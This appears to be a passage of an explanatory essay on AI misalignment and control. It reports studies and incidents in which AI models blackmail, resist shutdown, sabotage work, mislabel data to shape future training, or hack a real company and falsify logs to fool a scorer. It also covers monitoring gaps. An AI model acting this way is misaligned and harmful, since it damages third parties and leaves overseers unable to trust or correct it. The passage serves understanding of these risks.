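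Real cases are much milder. Thorstad (2026), a philosopher who doubts that AI will seize power, describes several in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Others wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick. It learned to turn the red brick on end instead. In both cases, the researchers rewarded something close to what they wanted, and the system learned to get the reward without doing what they wanted.

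A more capable system might take control of its own reward. Bengio calls this wireheading, after experiments in which animals pressed a lever that sent pleasure straight to their brains and neglected to eat. The system would then have a reason to stop people from cutting off its reward, whatever job they had given it.

Thorstad replies that modern language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that developers no longer have to list every exception to an instruction. But what a model says it would do is weak evidence of what it will do when it has tools and a task to finish. Reinforcement learning also still relies on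 scores, and a model can understand what its developers want while training rewards it for something else.

### Goals that a system learns wrongly

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when it is scored correctly. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to value collecting keys as well as opening chests. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees as fast as it could where they were plentiful, then deforested new places where they were scarcer.

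Nobody could have found the problem in the key collector's training score. In a hypothetical training level with ten chests and three keys, an agent that wants to open chests will pick up all three keys, and so will an agent that wants keys. The two behave differently only when keys are plentiful, so developers have to test the agent in situations where the possible goals lead to different behavior. Such testing is easy in a small game but much harder for a general-purpose agent, because developers may not think of the goal it has learned.

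Thorstad expects this problem to shrink as developers train systems on a wider range of situations, because a language model trained on nearly every subject is unlikely to confuse keys with chests. He also points out, correctly, that no known example comes close to the kind of error that would lead a system to disempower humanity. Many of the examples involve very simple systems. Wider training helps distinguish between goals only if they would lead to different behavior in the added situations.

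### Instrumental goals

Even a goal that developers state and teach correctly can lead to trouble, because some steps help with almost any goal. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep its website online all year. Spare servers and the administrator's password would help the agent do this, and being switched off would prevent it. The agent could therefore come to seek resources, access and its own survival, although the company mentioned none of them.

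Bengio gives more extreme examples. An AI system might turn most of the planet into computing equipment to do its job better, or a military system ordered to destroy an enemy's computers might treat the enemy's people as obstacles. In both cases, a modest omission in the instructions leads to disaster because the system pursues instrumental goals.

He thinks competition could make such systems more common. Researchers, companies and hackers constantly try small changes to AI systems and copy whatever works best. If more autonomous systems tend to do better, this selection will favour autonomy even if nobody intends it, much as farmers changed crops over generations by saving seed from their best plants.

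Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often treat as one: that power may be useful for many goals, that agents may therefore pursue it, and that they may pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He says money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The website agent might likewise value the spare servers and still respect a rule against taking them without permission. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that an agent's other values would be too weak to restrain it.

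### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to give the argument about instrumental goals a mathematical basis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their theory is easiest to understand through a simple example.

Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off or stay on and go to a library, a garden or a workshop, where it will remain. Each of these four outcomes has a reward, and the agent always chooses the highest. The rewards are 10, 7, 3 and 0, but we don't know which belongs to which outcome. There are 24 ways to assign them. Being switched off has the reward of 10 in six of these, and one of the three places has it in the other 18. The agent therefore chooses to stay on in three quarters of the possible assignments.

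The same fraction holds for any four different rewards, and also if we draw each reward at random from the same range. With n rooms instead of three, staying on is best in n out of n + 1 cases. Staying on is usually best because it leaves more outcomes to choose from, even though the agent has no fear of death and gains nothing just for being on.

Turner and colleagues generalise this to a large class of environments. Suppose one choice leads to a set of outcomes that contains a copy of the set another choice leads to. Roughly, among the rearrangements of rewards that favour one choice over the other, at least half favour the choice with the larger set. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, being caught leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. An agent that optimises long-run average reward will therefore tend to avoid the ghosts under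 most ways of assigning rewards, even though most of those assignments look nothing like the game's real scoring.

They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect from state s onward, and R(s) is the reward for starting there, which the agent can no longer affect. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front converts a total into a reward per step. If each reward in the toy case is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent that is off has a power of 0.5, because it has no choice of reward. An agent that is on can pick the best of three rooms, which gives it a power of 0.75.

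### What the theorem leaves out

Developers choose rewards deliberately, not at random. If they assign the reward of 10 to being off, the agent in the toy case will let people switch it off, even though 18 other arrangements exist. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that this may be hard. They also say that their results don't prove that a superintelligence would seek power. The proofs cover agents that always act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe, and real trained systems rarely act optimally.

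Later work relaxes some of these conditions. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that many non-optimal decision rules have similar tendencies, provided that changing a rule's settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the theory to trained systems, but only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner has since argued that they generally don't. Training adjusts a model's weights according to a reward, but the resulting model need not try to obtain that reward. *The Veto Variable* also describes a 2023 paper in which Krakovna and Kramar argue that an agent that learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.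 It is still not known whether today's most capable models treat shutdown as something to avoid.

Thorstad raises a deeper objection to counting outcomes. Suppose developers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, his name for a large set of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, such as counting different sheep. If the toy case had four such states and three rooms, the best outcome would lie in Dreamland in four cases out of seven. By this reasoning, developers could make most agents harmless just by adding more sheep to count. That is absurd, so the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what a real agent will do.

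Because of Dreamland, the theorem cannot be used to predict how often AI systems will resist shutdown. Dreamland weakens the argument about the website agent less, because that agent has to stay on to do its particular job and would gain nothing from Dreamland. The theorem still establishes that an agent can avoid shutdown without any human-like instinct for survival.

### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

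LeCun denies that such an instinct would appear by itself. In his TIME interview, he says that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him and Bengio, expects a more intelligent entity to want to take over, and he calls this expectation "just wrong". He traces the wish to dominate to social evolution and cites the solitary orangutan as support. On this view, people who expect AI to seize power are projecting their own nature onto a machine.

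Bengio partly agrees. He says evolution gave animals a strong survival instinct because those without one died out, and he thinks developers should avoid building anything similar into AI. But his argument about instrumental goals doesn't depend on AI having such an instinct. Companies that clear rainforest for palm oil want the land and have no wish to rule over orangutans, but the orangutans still lose their homes.

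LeCun's point refutes the idea that intelligence alone makes a machine want power. But a machine with a goal might still seek power to achieve it, and machines built to his objective-driven design would have goals. He would presumably reply that their guardrails would rule out harmful ways of reaching those goals, much as planning laws can protect a forest. Then safety depends on the guardrails, and the machine's lack of a desire to dominate adds little. Thorstad's bank example may help LeCun more than the orangutan example does, because it explains how an agent could recognize that power would be useful and still decline to take it.

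### Blackmail in a fictional company

Researchers can test whether current models act on instrumental goals by putting them in made-up situations. The best-known such experiment is Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", its term for harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative while working as an agent. Nolan (2025) describes the study in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*.

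Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. In the main scenario, the model worked at a fictional company and could read the company's emails. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer over the affair in 96 per cent of runs. The rate was 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, where a fictional executive planned to replace the model and his agenda conflicted with its goal, most models took actions that led to his death.

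The experiments show that models from different developers, which would normally refuse harmful requests, could choose a harmful act that nobody had asked for. The blackmail rates don't estimate how often an office assistant would threaten its manager, because Anthropic's researchers deliberately "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". They wrote that real jobs usually offer other options, such as raising an objection, and called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived".

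Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the same test. In one effective method, Anthropic trained a model on a small set of conversations in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas, and its rate of agentic misalignment fell to zero. The conversations involved no tools or autonomous work, so the model had learned something broader than a rule against blackmailing engineers.

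This supports LeCun's view that engineers can find failures and repair them. But the scenario became famous, and models can sometimes recognise a test, so a perfect score on it is weaker evidence than good behaviour in unpublished scenarios.

### Shutdown tests and ambiguous instructions

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested shutdown more directly in 2025. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. Several leading models sometimes interfered with the shutdown, even when their instructions told them not to. Under some instructions, the rate of interference reached 97 per cent.

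In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation for the resistance than self-preservation. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it may have been unclear which instruction mattered more. When they made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting.

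Schlatter and colleagues also found that models resisted shutdown more when the instructions suggested that they would never run again. Ambiguity about priorities doesn't easily explain this, but the strong effect of clearer instructions counts against a fixed desire to survive. The practical risk is harder to dismiss, because people often give ambiguous instructions.

### Cheating that spreads

The scenarios so far tested models that had already been trained. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) examined how training itself could create unwanted goals. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, as the agent with the bucket did.

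MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. It learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with people who had harmful aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of runs. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

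One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared. Similarly, people can bluff at poker without becoming dishonest elsewhere. The result suggests that a narrow set of tasks can teach a model a general lesson about what kind of agent it is.

This study is the best laboratory evidence against Thorstad's expectation that wide training will keep learned goals from going badly wrong, because the model had already learned from a vast range of text. However, the researchers told the model how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would work. The study shows that reward hacking can cause broader misalignment, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

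### The comparison with ape-language research

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute think this field has been too quick to see human motives in machines. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues compare the field with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe once made the signs for "water" and "bird" near a swan. Some people thought she had invented a word for the swan, but she may have been naming the water and then the bird.

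Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers studying language in apes relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human traits too freely and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. They see the same weaknesses in studies of AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. A dramatic transcript can make a model appear to be scheming, much as a well-timed sign can make an ape appear to use language. Researchers need to compare such cases with others in which the supposed motive is absent.

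This is a fair criticism of headlines about blackmail, but it doesn't apply equally to every experiment. Rajamanoharan and Nanda changed the instruction that might have caused the behaviour, and MacDiarmid and colleagues compared different kinds of training. The analogy is also limited. Whether Washoe understood grammar made little difference to anyone's safety, but an agent that damages a hospital's records does harm whether or not it has a plan.

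### Tests on newer models

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) returned to the subject in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, with newer models and new scenarios. They searched for failures in simulated workplaces, then ran each workplace scenario 20 times per model and had another model classify the results.

In one scenario, an agent at a fictional AI laboratory had objected to an experiment on another model, and the project's leader had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, telling the team in eight and hiding what it had done in the other 11. In one hidden case, it made the experiment ineffective, reported a successful run and admitted the change only when the leader asked directly. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Many of those ten interfered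 openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in seven.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted covertly in 11 of 20 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 34 and 74 per cent. The researchers had also adjusted the scenario while testing it on a few models, including Gemini, so another version might have led a different model to act covertly. In 12 runs, Gemini's output mentioned that it might be in a test. It acted covertly in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, too small a difference to show that suspicion of a test caused the behaviour.

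In another scenario, a fictional company founder asked an agent to help him hide a suspicious payment from investors. GPT-5.5 altered company records for him in 13 of 20 runs, which is misuse rather than rogue behaviour because the agent did what its user wanted. In at least one other run, it discovered the fraud and disobeyed him by warning the investors. A stable goal of protecting either the founder or the investors would not explain both failures.

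### Telling confusion, role-play and stable goals apart

An agent that resists shutdown may have misunderstood its instructions. It may be continuing a familiar kind of story, since its training text includes plenty of fiction about machines that fight for survival. Or it may have a stable goal that shutdown would keep it from achieving. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by changing one feature of the situation at a time.

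Suppose a model resists shutdown in 60 per cent of runs. The table shows what different changes might reveal.

| Change to the test | Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| State clearly that shutdown comes first | Falls to zero | Confusion about priorities |
| Replace dramatic emails with dull ones, keeping the same stakes | Falls to 5 per cent | Role-play |
| Let another system finish the task after shutdown | Falls to 5 per cent | Staying on was an instrumental goal |
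| Make all three changes | Stays near 60 per cent | Staying on may be a goal in itself |

One set of results would not establish whether a model has a stable goal, because the model could hide that goal in some versions of the test. The evidence for a stable goal would be stronger if the same aim explained the model's actions in unrelated jobs, especially when pursuing it meant giving up something else the model had been trained to do. The model's written reasoning can help, but Lynch and colleagues treat it with caution because it may not reflect what caused the action.

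The reason a system misbehaves matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Clearer instructions can fix confusion, and more varied training may discourage role-play, but a stable goal could survive both. Even a system that believes it is acting out a fiction can do real harm if its actions have real effects.

The most informative of the 2026 experiments reverses the consequences of an action while leaving everything else the same. Lynch and colleagues showed models conversations in which an AI system had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help run a surveillance system. The model had to say whether the AI system had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no. In one version, the model was told that developers would use its answer to discourage such refusals in future models. In the reversed version, developers would instead discourage examples that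 received the wrong answer, so answering wrongly would no longer protect the refusals.

Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer in 74.4 per cent of attempts when the truth would discourage refusals, but in only 3.3 per cent when the consequences were reversed. For Claude Mythos Preview, the rate fell from 85.6 to 16.7 per cent. The question and the records were the same in both versions, so confusion about the question can't explain so large a change. Four models from other developers gave wrong answers in 1 to 14 per cent of attempts in the first version, but Lynch and colleagues had chosen records involving values that Claude models tend to defend. Different records might have revealed similar behaviour in the other models.

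A loosely worded question caused some of the errors. When Lynch and colleagues defined "following the instruction" more strictly, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 6.7 per cent, although it often declined to answer. In another version, they kept the looser wording but formally allowed models to decline to label, and the Claude models mostly did. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong answer in 26.7 per cent of attempts, and Opus 4.8 in 16.7 per cent. When they reversed the consequences, no Claude model gave the wrong answer in more than 3.3 per cent of attempts.

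These models seem to have been protecting a value that many people share, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they were seeking power or survival. Their behavior is still accidental misalignment, because the developer asked for an accurate label and the model gave a false one to influence how developers would train later models. A developer that used such labels to check its systems could overestimate how obedient those systems were.

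## What the unauthorised actions of 2026 show

Researchers invented most of the companies and people in those experiments, so the models that misbehaved did no harm outside the laboratory. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked a real company, Hugging Face, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets.

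LeCun says that agents in cases like the Hugging Face one did what people asked of them, in badly built sandboxes. Bengio and others see such cases as the expected start of a loss of control. The Hugging Face case is the best test of these two readings because there are two detailed accounts of it. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the same day. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Three people could not read nearly that much, so they relied heavily on AI systems for the analysis, and they warn that these systems were often unreliable.

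### What OpenAI had asked the agents to do

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which it must use to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw and a warning that any other approach would fail. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking requests. It intended each agent to work alone in its sandbox, without access to the other agents or the open internet.

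Many of the tasks had no solution, because agents could not reach the flag through the specified flaw. The test's creators had not intended any tasks to be unsolvable, but estimated that 30 to 40 per cent were. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, 93 per cent were among these 198, so agents were nearly 50 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

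About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the public one.

### From a request for help to an attack

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a message asking other agents for ideas. Others replied, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. "We've found other agents!" one of them wrote in its reasoning. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

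The agents could soon work out the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, so they spent the next few days trying to fool it. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI ran no such check, and an agent could have passed by just submitting the flag.

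The agents divided up the work. One agent with a large computing budget became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent with plenty left hesitated to give up its chance of passing, then agreed after others urged it on, reasoning that its chance might already be close to zero.

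The agents targeted Hugging Face to get private data that might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent obtained credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and shared them on the board. When agents first extracted data from the company's servers the next morning, hundreds of others stopped their other work to join in. Wijk and colleagues examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90 per cent quickly took part.

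They also had an AI system classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

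About 60 of them were motivated mainly by the scorer and about 30 by solutions. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications closely, so the figures are uncertain, but both accounts agree that the agents were trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, also told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

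### The damage and who noticed it

The agents still did harm. OpenAI reports that they ran commands on 41 of the server workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data to public pages. One agent changed a private repository, but the change never reached the live product. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

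Hugging Face detected the attack itself. On 13 July it cut off the agents that were still active, and on 16 July it announced the breach without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it had also notified law enforcement. The day after the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI learned of its own part only on 20 July. An alert about its internal systems the day before had led investigators to files that agents had stored, some of which contained Hugging Face credentials.

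None of the agents told a human. Only three to six of the transcripts show an agent considering it. One agent reasoned that reporting the exposed credentials wasn't its task, and another wrote that it had no user to notify.

The attack also had a history. Four episodes from OpenAI's report show how far the behaviour had already gone before July, and what followed.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did without instruction | Reported effect | Who noticed first |
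|---|---|---|---|
| May | Left one another notes during training and reached the internet | No harm reported | A team at OpenAI |
| 26 June to 5 July | Took administrator control of an internal software service | An outage on 4 July | OpenAI's monitoring |
| 8 to 13 July | Worked together to fool the scorer and attacked Hugging Face | Theft of private data, code and credentials | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of part of OpenAI's research systems | Possible exposure of some internal systems to the internet | OpenAI's monitoring |

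A monitoring tool flagged the second episode on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that it did not need to be stopped. After the outage, OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, but the managers in charge of incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

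### Incidents involving other developers

Other developers have had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta have said that their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

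The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8 per cent) of its cyber tests. Agents in such tests are instructed to hack something, so we cannot expect the same rate from an agent that books flights. Wijk and colleagues mention that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards, which suggests that the behaviour doesn't depend on one developer's training.

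In October, the developer Cohere said that Qwen3.8, a model from China's Alibaba, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Cohere competes with Alibaba, so its account needs independent confirmation.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The state alleges that the company created a public nuisance and broke unfair competition law by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled the public about how safe its testing was. The state is asking the court for financial penalties and an order that OpenAI change its practices. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

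According to NPR, California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company admitted to the attorney general's office that it "lost control" of its agents over 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the complaint also describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

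OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. In a statement quoted by The Vanguard USA, he also said that OpenAI had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The fact that rivals have the same problem may be relevant to how unusual OpenAI's conduct was, but it doesn't answer the state's charge that the safeguards were too weak.

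The figure of 80 incidents is hard to interpret. The state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them. Some may have been minor, and others may have resembled the attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents but could count as a single incident. The figure also can't be converted into a rate, because OpenAI runs enormous numbers of agents and the public doesn't know how many could have caused such an incident.

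### Did the agents do what they were asked?

In LeCun's view, the attacks were preventable and the agents were only following instructions. The first claim has a lot of support. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, switched off safeguards and restarted the tests after two alerts. Anthropic's evaluations were misconfigured. Causes like these would probably be enough for an engineer investigating a factory fire to start writing recommendations.

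OpenAI has also tested some remedies. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they were given the standing instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI's customers get. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI checked. OpenAI produced these results itself, after it knew what to look for. The risk might also fall by less than the tendency does, since only a few agents made the main discoveries and hundreds of others then copied them.

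The second part of LeCun's reading doesn't fit the record. The instructions allowed one method of attack on one target, so attacking Hugging Face broke them, even if its security was weak. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of the task, and Wijk and colleagues found none that concluded the attack was an intended part of it. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

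LeCun could reply that developers also ask for behaviour through training, and that these models had learned to get high scores by any means available. OpenAI's findings support this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate some software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it exactly and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating and attempts to probe off-limits systems both became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

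But anyone who makes this defence concedes the main point to people who worry about misalignment, because a model that learns to get high scores by any means has learned something its developers didn't intend. OpenAI itself describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" in its report summary. The case also fills a gap left by Anthropic's earlier experiment on reward hacking. Researchers in that experiment taught a model how to cheat, whereas OpenAI's research model learned to cheat without anyone setting out to teach it.

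### Was this the start of a loss of control?

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last one people get. OpenAI has also used the phrase "warning shot". A reader of the post offered a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks and found that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped.

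This simpler explanation is close to Bengio's argument about instrumental goals. In the sample of 100 agents, 66 gave shared infrastructure or credentials as a reason for joining the attack. They did not need to be hostile toward people to join, but the attack could still have harmed many people if the target had been a hospital.

The agents' persistence also fits that argument, although here OpenAI had trained for it. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to find the message board and use it. Persistence is useful when an agent is debugging a program overnight, but it becomes dangerous when the task is impossible and the agent tries to get around every obstacle, including rules.

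The usual argument about instrumental goals predicts that an agent will try to keep running, but many of these agents accepted experiments that would probably end their runs. Some believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing, so they had little to lose. Others wrote that they wanted to help their peers. This behaviour is evidence that the model lacks a strong drive for self-preservation and is disposed to cooperate with other agents, even when that breaks the rules. OpenAI thinks the disposition carried over from training in which it gave agents an approved tool for working together.

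That disposition may worry institutions more than self-preservation would. Some safety proposals rely on AI systems checking one another, and these agents could easily have reported misconduct by others. A few did show restraint. One agent refused to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious. In another case, an agent asked the board whether to email the owner of a private dataset, and a second agent vetoed the idea because it would amount to manipulating a person. The agent that asked probably continued hacking.

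The evidence on concealment is similarly mixed. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and agents successfully falsified entries in 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. The falsified entries Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer. Agents reasoned much less often about deceiving humans. A few gave harmful files innocent descriptions when they uploaded them to Hugging Face. An agent trying to escape human control would have had more reason to hide from people than from a scorer, but Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that better concealment would have been harder for them to find.

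### What people could still do

Whether anyone lost control depends on which kind of control one means. For nine days after the attack began, OpenAI didn't know that its agents had broken into another company, so it couldn't direct or correct them. This resembles the passive loss of control that Barrett and colleagues describe.

The July attack fell short of a loss of control in the full sense, because there is no sign that anyone tried to stop the agents and failed. Hugging Face revoked their access on 13 July. Some of the remaining agents noted that their credentials had stopped working, and one supposed that the server was overloaded and decided to wait. OpenAI stopped the evaluations on 20 July and had stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July.

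That is only partly reassuring, because the attack had begun to wind down before anyone acted. In the early hours of 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process ended the agents' runs but could not identify it. The attackers also had no apparent plan for surviving a shutdown, so the case is little evidence of how hard it would be to stop agents that had one.

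On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems. It was enough for one agent to leave useful files and for another with a similar task to find them, so no single agent had to keep a goal for a week.

These were rogue systems in the broad sense, and they arose by accident. But the documented cases come from training and testing, often with weakened safeguards, so they don't show how often agents behave this way for ordinary customers.

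The unauthorised actions also don't reveal a lasting goal of the agents' own. The behaviour OpenAI found in its training records looks more like a habit. In one case, an agent had to publish a social media post with a particular time, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the computer it was working on and changed the time. It broke the rules to complete a trivial task that somebody else had set, as the ExploitGym agents did later.

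Investigators could learn more by giving the research model a wide range of jobs and seeing whether the same aim kept appearing. Wijk and colleagues could not do this. Their agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a broader pattern. They also could not question the model, because OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and barred even its own researchers from using it.

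## Monitoring for misaligned systems

Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did, although the agents were running on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it had no monitors for misaligned behaviour running in the cybersecurity tests where the attack began. Besides a developer's monitors, cloud providers, the public, victims and staff can also spot a rogue system, and each can see things that the others can't.

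### What the developer can see

A system's developer is usually best placed to monitor it. The developer can record an agent's actions, such as the commands it runs and the files it opens, as well as its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering or acting. The chain of thought may help explain why the agent acted, for example whether it deleted a folder to tidy up or to destroy evidence.

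A single action may reveal little. A hospital would see nothing odd in a nurse taking one dose of morphine from a cupboard, but would be alarmed if the nurse took forty in a week for discharged patients. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal use of a model able to work for very long periods because it was taking unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI then built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has checked it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the misses to be low-severity.

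A developer can still miss whatever it doesn't record or review. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviews only a 0.2 per cent sample of some of its internal traffic, and that the incidents in its own cybersecurity tests occurred in the traffic it only samples. At that rate, a reviewer would have about a 2 per cent chance of seeing at least one of 10 dangerous runs, but a 75 per cent chance of seeing at least one of 700. Sampling therefore works reasonably well for finding common problems but poorly for rare ones.

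Google DeepMind proposes to measure monitoring by its coverage, ability to detect misbehaviour and response time. A weakness in any one of these can let dangerous actions through. If monitors cover 90 per cent of an agent's work, detect 95 per cent of the dangerous actions they cover, and alert someone in time in half of those cases, the developer stops only about 43 per cent of dangerous actions (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.5).

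### What outsiders can see

Cloud providers rent out the computers that many AI systems run on, and they record who opened each account, how much computing power it uses and who pays. A system that copied itself to rented machines would leave traces in those records. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, think inference (running a trained model to get its output) is the most reliable place to look. A highly capable agent needs inference for every step of its reasoning, and a few cloud providers supply most inference.

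But a provider can see that a customer has doubled its use of a model without knowing whether the cause is a rogue agent or a successful product. It would also miss any model running on privately owned hardware and any agent that stays within its owner's normal account.

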